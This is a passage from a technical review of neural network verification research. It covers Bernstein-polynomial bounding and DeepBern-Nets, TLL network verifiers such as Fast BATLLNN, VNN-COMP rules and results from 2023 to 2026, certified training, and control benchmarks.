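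*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) applied this to ordinary ReLU networks. The tool encloses each ReLU between two polynomials. The upper polynomial's coefficients are the ReLU's values at evenly spaced points. The lower one is the same curve shifted down until it touches the ReLU at zero. For inputs between −1 and 1 and degree 2, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, so the upper curve is (x + 1)²/4 and the lower is (x + 1)²/4 − 1/4. The tool passes these curves from layer to layer to track how each unit depends on the network's inputs.

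The curves can give looser or tighter bounds than straight lines, depending on their degree. For inputs between −6 and 10, the area between the two curves is 37.5 at degree 2, 28.1 at degree 3 and 16.9 at degree 8. The triangular relaxation that PeregriNN uses has an area of ½ × 6 × 10 = 30, so the curves are looser at degree 2 and much tighter at degree 8. Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues give the triangle an area of 80, but that figure omits the constraint that the output is at least as large as the input, so it overstates the advantage of the curves.

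The reported results on whole networks are better evidence. On real controllers, the bounds were about half as loose as those of alpha-CROWN, the bounding method in the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2022. The tool also processed networks with more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes.

The main drawback is memory use. Degrees multiply from layer to layer, so two hidden layers of degree-2 approximations give polynomials of degree 4 in each input. Storing one such polynomial in n inputs takes 5^n coefficients, which is 25 for two inputs, 78,125 for seven, and about 763 billion for 17. In the tests, running time began to climb quickly after seven inputs. The tool can keep the degree down by replacing the curves with straight lines every few layers, but this loosens the bounds.

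*BERN-NN-IBF*, a later version by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, replaces these large arrays with a compact two-dimensional form. It also uses the best quadratic lower bound from a certain family, instead of shifting the upper curve to get the lower one. On the interval from −6 to 10, the new bound shrinks the area of the degree-2 band from 37.5 to about 26.7, slightly less than the triangle's.

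### Replacing the ReLU

*DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) replaces the ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial instead of approximating it with one. Each unit applies its polynomial to its weighted sum, and training adjusts the polynomial's coefficients along with the weights. Because the activation is already a polynomial, this step introduces no approximation error. The smallest and largest coefficients immediately bound the unit's output.

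A Bernstein polynomial needs a known interval, so training must track the range of values each unit can receive. Before every update, the procedure propagates the range of possible inputs through the network and stores the resulting interval at each unit. To verify a property on a smaller set of inputs, such as all images close to a given one, a method called Bern-IBP recomputes the coefficients on the narrower intervals, as in the split of x − x², and takes the new bounds from them.

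Ordinary polynomial activations are hard to train because their slopes can grow very large for large inputs. On an interval of length 1, Bernstein form limits the slope of a degree-n unit to 2n times its largest coefficient.

Khedr and Shoukry first trained networks to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool the network. They then measured certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification. The share of images that withstand a strong attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, since a sound verifier cannot certify an image whose classification the attack has changed.

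| Data and parameters | Permitted change per pixel | Certified | Limit from attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 190,426 | 0.01 | 88.7% | 96.0% | 1.4 s |
| Digits, 905,882 | 0.03 | 56.5% | 90.6% | 2.1 s |
| Digits, 905,882 | 0.1 | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.0 s |
| Photos, 258,626 | 2/255 | 33.5% | 35.8% | 1.8 s |
| Photos, 1,235,994 | 2/255 | 14.7% | 36.7% | 4.3 s |

The speed is impressive for networks of this size, but certified accuracy is about 2 to 34 percentage points below the attack limit. The larger digit network has a higher certified accuracy for the larger change than for the smaller one. Certifying a larger change is always harder for the same network, so Khedr and Shoukry probably trained a separate network for each setting. Standard interval propagation certified none of the images in these tests. That shows the value of using the Bernstein coefficients, but interval propagation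 is a weak baseline because it ignores the structure of the polynomials.

In a second, more demanding comparison, Khedr and Shoukry included the bounds in the training objective, so the networks learned to be easy to certify. They compared the results with the best figures for ReLU networks of the same architectures in a published benchmark. Each cell below gives certified accuracy in percent, Bernstein first and ReLU second.

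| Network | Digits, 0.1 | Digits, 0.3 | Photos, 2/255 | Photos, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, small | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| Fully connected, medium | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| Fully connected, deep | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| Convolutional, small | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
| Convolutional, medium | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
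| Convolutional, large | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

The Bernstein networks win 13 of the 24 comparisons, tie three and lose eight. All eight losses are among the convolutional networks, the kind designed for images, and the largest convolutional network loses every time, twice by more than ten points. The 2023 preprint listed state-of-the-art certified accuracy among its results. In the version published in 2024, Khedr and Shoukry say they do not claim the best results on these data sets, and that such results usually take much longer training.

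The third experiment is closest to the lab's own subject. Khedr and Shoukry trained a ReLU network and a Bernstein network of the same shape, on the same data, to control a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and linear motion. They computed the set of states the quadrotor could reach under each network over six time steps, using CROWN and alpha-CROWN to bound the ReLU network. The computed sets were much closer to the true ones for the Bernstein network. Tight sets matter because any overestimate at one step becomes part of the starting set for the next.

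### What the designs give up

DeepBern-Nets move work from verification to training. Khedr and Shoukry found that computing the bounds adds between 0.2 and 5 times the normal training time, so a one-hour run would take from 72 minutes to six hours. The added time grows with the degree of the polynomials. It may be worthwhile for a controller that is trained once and then checked for safety many times, as in a multi-step analysis of a vehicle's motion.

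The guarantee also fails if an input leaves the range assumed in training. At x = 2, for example, x − x² equals −2, far outside the bounds its coefficients give on the interval from 0 to 1. An engineer can rescale sensor readings to fit a fixed range, but then has to make sure no reading falls outside it.

Unlike the algorithms for TLL networks, Bern-IBP is incomplete. When its bounds are too loose, it returns "unknown" and no counterexample. It bounds each polynomial well but uses plain interval arithmetic for the weighted sums between layers, which gives loose bounds, as in the absolute-value example. But it can handle images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, where listing regions would be infeasible. Albool and Shoukry later tightened the analysis by enclosing each Bernstein unit between two parallel lines and splitting the inputs where this reduces the error most.

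It is harder to tell how much the polynomials reduce ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained photo networks classified only 47% and 55% of unaltered test images correctly, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy by itself, and Khedr and Shoukry do not report results for ReLU networks trained in the same way.

There is even less evidence about how easily TLL networks learn or how accurate they become, because the networks in both sets of verification tests had random weights and performed no task. Ferlez and colleagues point to the lab's other work on designing TLL controllers directly, which would avoid converting a trained deep network into a TLL network. They leave the conversion, and the growth in size it might cause, as an open problem.

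## Who outside the lab has used its tools and ideas?

Researchers elsewhere have repeatedly used a set of TLL networks that the lab's James Ferlez prepared as test problems for neural network verifiers. They are used in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, where the organizers run verifiers from different research groups on the same problems. The lab also entered its own verifier, Fast BATLLNN, but the test problems have stayed in the competition longer.

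Ferlez has put three pieces of TLL software online.

| Software | Purpose | Latest competition use found |
|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | Verifies upper and lower limits on the outputs of TLL networks | 2023 |
| TLLnet | Builds TLL networks and exports them to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks | 2026 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Supplies TLL networks with properties to check | 2026 |

Fast BATLLNN runs on an ordinary processor and needs no licensed software. Four of the six other verifiers in the 2023 competition were listed with a license for MATLAB or Gurobi, a commercial optimizer.

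### How the competition keeps score

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) sets out the competition's rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reported a violation has to supply an input that causes it, and the organizers then run the network on that input.

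Each benchmark is a set of related problems. The best verifier on each benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get a proportional share. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so doing well on many of them matters a great deal. In 2023 the organizers dropped a bonus for fast answers, and since then speed hasn't affected the score as long as a verifier meets the time limit.

Both rules put Fast BATLLNN at a disadvantage. It accepts only TLL networks, so in 2023 it could enter one of the ten scored benchmarks, the one Ferlez had made. It solved all 32 problems there, with 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples, and earned the maximum 100 points available to it, but finished last of seven. Alpha-Beta-CROWN won with 930.9. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University and the University of Nebraska, came sixth with 176.4 from six benchmarks, even though the organizers marked 35 of its answers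 as incorrect and none of Fast BATLLNN's.

The ranking is therefore a poor measure of how well Fast BATLLNN does its job. The results on the TLL benchmark itself are more informative but less flattering, because Alpha-Beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a general verifier from George Mason University, also settled all 32 problems, and did so without using the max-min structure. Fast BATLLNN started fastest of the seven, in 0.3 seconds against 5.7 for Alpha-Beta-CROWN, and it ran on a basic machine while Alpha-Beta-CROWN had a graphics processor, but the competition gave no credit for either.

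The organizers have also had to account for rounding in the rules, a problem Khedr warned about in the lab's own work. In 2025 they found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, but if the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points. The organizers do not use such a counterexample to penalize a rival that claimed a proof.

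### The TLL benchmark

Ferlez proposed the benchmark to compare verifiers built for TLL networks with general ones. It has 240 random networks, 30 in each of eight sizes. The number of affine functions N equals the number of sets M, and both rise from 8 to 64 in steps of 8. Every network has two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and one output. All the problems in a benchmark must fit into six hours of computing time, so each competition uses only some of the networks. With 32 problems, the average time limit can be at most about 11 minutes.

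Each property is a claim that the network's output always stays above, or always stays below, a random threshold. Ferlez sampled the network's output to make the threshold about equally likely to fall inside or outside the output range. A threshold inside the range makes the property false in either direction, because some outputs are above it and some are below, while a threshold outside the range makes the property true in only one direction. About three quarters of the properties should therefore be false, a bias Ferlez acknowledges. In 2026, however, only 12 of the 32 were false, which suggests that the thresholds fell outside the range more often than intended. The larger share of true properties made the test harder, since they usually take longer to settle.

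*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues list 13 for 2026. None of them comes from Irvine or is specific to TLL networks, so the comparison that Ferlez had in mind no longer takes place. The entrants still voted the TLL benchmark into the main track in both years, which required support from at least half of them.

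This is good evidence that outsiders find the problems useful, but not that they want to build TLL networks, because the benchmark's networks are random. Developers may simply like a small benchmark that most verifiers can read. Of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe, only those in the TLL benchmark follow one of the lab's designs. But a verifier competition would show only part of any wider adoption, since an engineer who used a TLL controller in a product would have no reason to enter.

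### General verifiers catch up

The table shows how many of the 32 TLL problems each of several verifiers settled. The 2023 entrants also ran on the previous year's problems, which earned no points. A dash means the verifier did not take part.

| Verifier | 2022 problems | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 32 | 32 | – | – |
| Alpha-Beta-CROWN | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| NeuralSAT | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
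| PyRAT | 26 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 32 | 32 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 32 |
| CORA | – | – | 32 | 31 |
| NNV | 21 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| nnenum | 22 | 18 | 18 | 14 |

The weaker verifiers mostly found counterexamples, so their totals overstate how well they prove properties. In 2026 nnenum proved only 3 of the 20 true properties, and NNV proved 8. SobolBox's perfect scores also deserve some caution, because in 2025 the organizers marked 55 of its answers on other benchmarks as wrong.

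Of the three general verifiers in the lab's own tests, nnenum solved the most problems and Alpha-Beta-CROWN the fewest. The order has since reversed, perhaps partly because Alpha-Beta-CROWN has better hardware in the competition, where it runs on a graphics processor.

The 2026 running times give a better idea of how much speed the TLL structure still offers. They cover four of the five verifiers that settled every instance.

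| Verifier | Average time per problem | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 5.3 s | 19.6 s |
| Vibecheck | 6.7 s | 34.7 s |
| NeuralSAT | 8.6 s | 15.8 s |
| SobolBox | 24.1 s | 71.4 s |

Alpha-Beta-CROWN, the fifth, took at most 7.6 seconds on each of the last four problems, which seem to involve the largest networks. NeuralSAT needed about 11 seconds for a proof even on the smallest networks, so most of its time depends little on network size.

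In the lab's tests, Fast BATLLNN needed about 0.07 seconds per problem. That would make it roughly 75 times faster than PyRAT and 120 times faster than NeuralSAT, though the comparison is rough because the machines and properties were different. It suggests that the special architecture still saves time, but the speedup is much smaller than the factor of about 1,000 that the lab measured against general verifiers on four cores.

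The difference between 0.07 and 5 seconds hardly matters for a single check, but it could matter to an engineer who has to verify a controller thousands of times, for example after every change during training. The gap might also widen on larger networks. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, took 2.7 seconds to prove the first property in the 2026 set and 441 seconds for one near the end. The benchmark leaves out the larger networks on which the lab tested Fast BATLLNN. Adding them would show whether the best general verifiers can keep up.

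### Why general verifiers improved

Alpha-Beta-CROWN won the competition in 2023, 2025 and 2026. It combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound, a search that splits a hard problem into easier cases. PeregriNN similarly splits problems by fixing units on or off. The two tools differ mainly in how they compute the bounds.

For an undecided unit with weighted sum z, the output y = max(0, z) is never less than αz, for any α between 0 and 1. A verifier can therefore choose α freely. Take the absolute-value network again, f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 2. Using α₁ for the first unit and α₂ for the second gives

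f(x) ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

The lower bound is −1 when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, but 0, the exact minimum, when α₁ = α₂. Alpha-Beta-CROWN searches for good α values by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts each α in the direction that raises the bound.

When Alpha-Beta-CROWN fixes a unit on or off, it adds that condition to the same bound calculation through another set of adjustable numbers, the "Beta" in its name. This lets a graphics processor work on many cases at once, whereas PeregriNN ran its convex solver on a single processor core. For small networks, Alpha-Beta-CROWN can also pass the problem to an exact optimizer, with its own bounds as a starting point.

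Most of the field has moved toward combining bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. The organizers concluded in 2023, 2025 and 2026 that the best verifiers work this way. These verifiers also handle convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models), which Fast BATLLNN does not accept.

Building a strong general verifier may also be getting easier. Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,278.6 points to Alpha-Beta-CROWN's 2,344.0. Its developers, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe, call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that AI writes from a person's instructions. If AI can do this much of the programming, an engineer has less reason to restrict a network's design so that a simple verifier can handle it. But AI could also make specialized verifiers easier to write, so it may not favor general ones.

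### Training ordinary networks to be verifiable

Certified training, which rewards a network for having good provable bounds, is another alternative to a special architecture. The lab trained its Bernstein networks this way, but most such work uses ordinary ReLU networks.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six convolutional networks in this way and proposed them as a benchmark for 2026. Three of them can be set beside the lab's results on small photos:

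| Network | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The best Bernstein network in the lab's comparison reached a certified accuracy of 49% for the smaller change, which was far behind, and 37% for the larger, which was slightly ahead. The networks and training methods differ too much to attribute either gap to the Bernstein polynomials alone.

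Kaulen's certified accuracies took a lot of computing. Alpha-Beta-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test cases, and 2,994 of them ran out of time. Those cases alone would occupy one machine for nearly five weeks. The unresolved cases also make it hard to compare networks. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it would reach 74.6% if every unresolved image were safe, against 72.6% for the standard network, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust.

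Kaulen argues that better training has limited practical value if nobody can verify the results with a reasonable amount of computation. The lab developed DeepBern-Nets for a similar reason, but Kaulen proposes a faster verifier as the remedy, and the benchmark is meant to encourage one. It contains 60 problems, including 18 that Alpha-Beta-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, Alpha-Beta-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and Vibecheck came next with 33.

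The CORA team, which has a similar aim, proposed a benchmark with short time limits to encourage fast verification. The networks all have the same ReLU architecture, but the team trained some in the standard way and others with methods meant to make verification easier. One of these methods, set-based training, passes whole sets of inputs through the network instead of single points. Unlike DeepBern-Nets, these methods don't change the network's units.

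### Changing networks to suit the verifier

Other groups change the networks themselves to make them easier to verify, but they usually make small adjustments to a familiar design rather than adopt a new one such as TLL.

The Alpha-Beta-CROWN team simplified vision transformers, which classify images. It used few layers and few attention heads, which relate different regions of an image to one another, and replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with a simpler one. Even so, Alpha-Beta-CROWN settled only 123 of the 200 problems in 2026.

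A benchmark on computer systems required a bigger change. It includes networks that predict where a database has stored a record. The original design was a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determined which network ran next. Verifiers had trouble with this switch, so the benchmark's developers trained one larger network to replace the tree. Verifiers would probably have the same trouble with Sun and Shoukry's switched controllers. A new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, may eventually help, because it allows several networks in one problem.

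Two other benchmarks are about control, the lab's main subject. In the first, the Alpha-Beta-CROWN team wanted to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure like energy that must keep falling as the quadrotor settles. The team trained a small ReLU network to approximate the quadrotor's motion, so that the whole problem contained only ReLU units. Alpha-Beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems in 2026, and no other verifier solved more than nine. These proofs apply only to the approximate motion, so Shoukry's warning about models that differ from the real machine applies here too.

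The second control benchmark, Cersyve, comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University. It covers control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, the researchers trained a safety certificate, a network that marks a set of states where the machine should remain safe. They combined the certificate, the controller and the machine's motion into a single network that a general verifier can take as input. The verifier has to prove that every marked state satisfies the safety limits and that the machine never leaves that set.

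Ferlez and Shoukry studied this forward-invariance question with TLL networks, and all their random examples failed the check. In 2026 Alpha-Beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each settled all 12 Cersyve problems, six of them with successful proofs. The higher success rate is unsurprising because the Cersyve researchers had trained their certificates for this purpose. Still, the results show that general verifiers can complete such proofs for small control tasks without a TLL controller.
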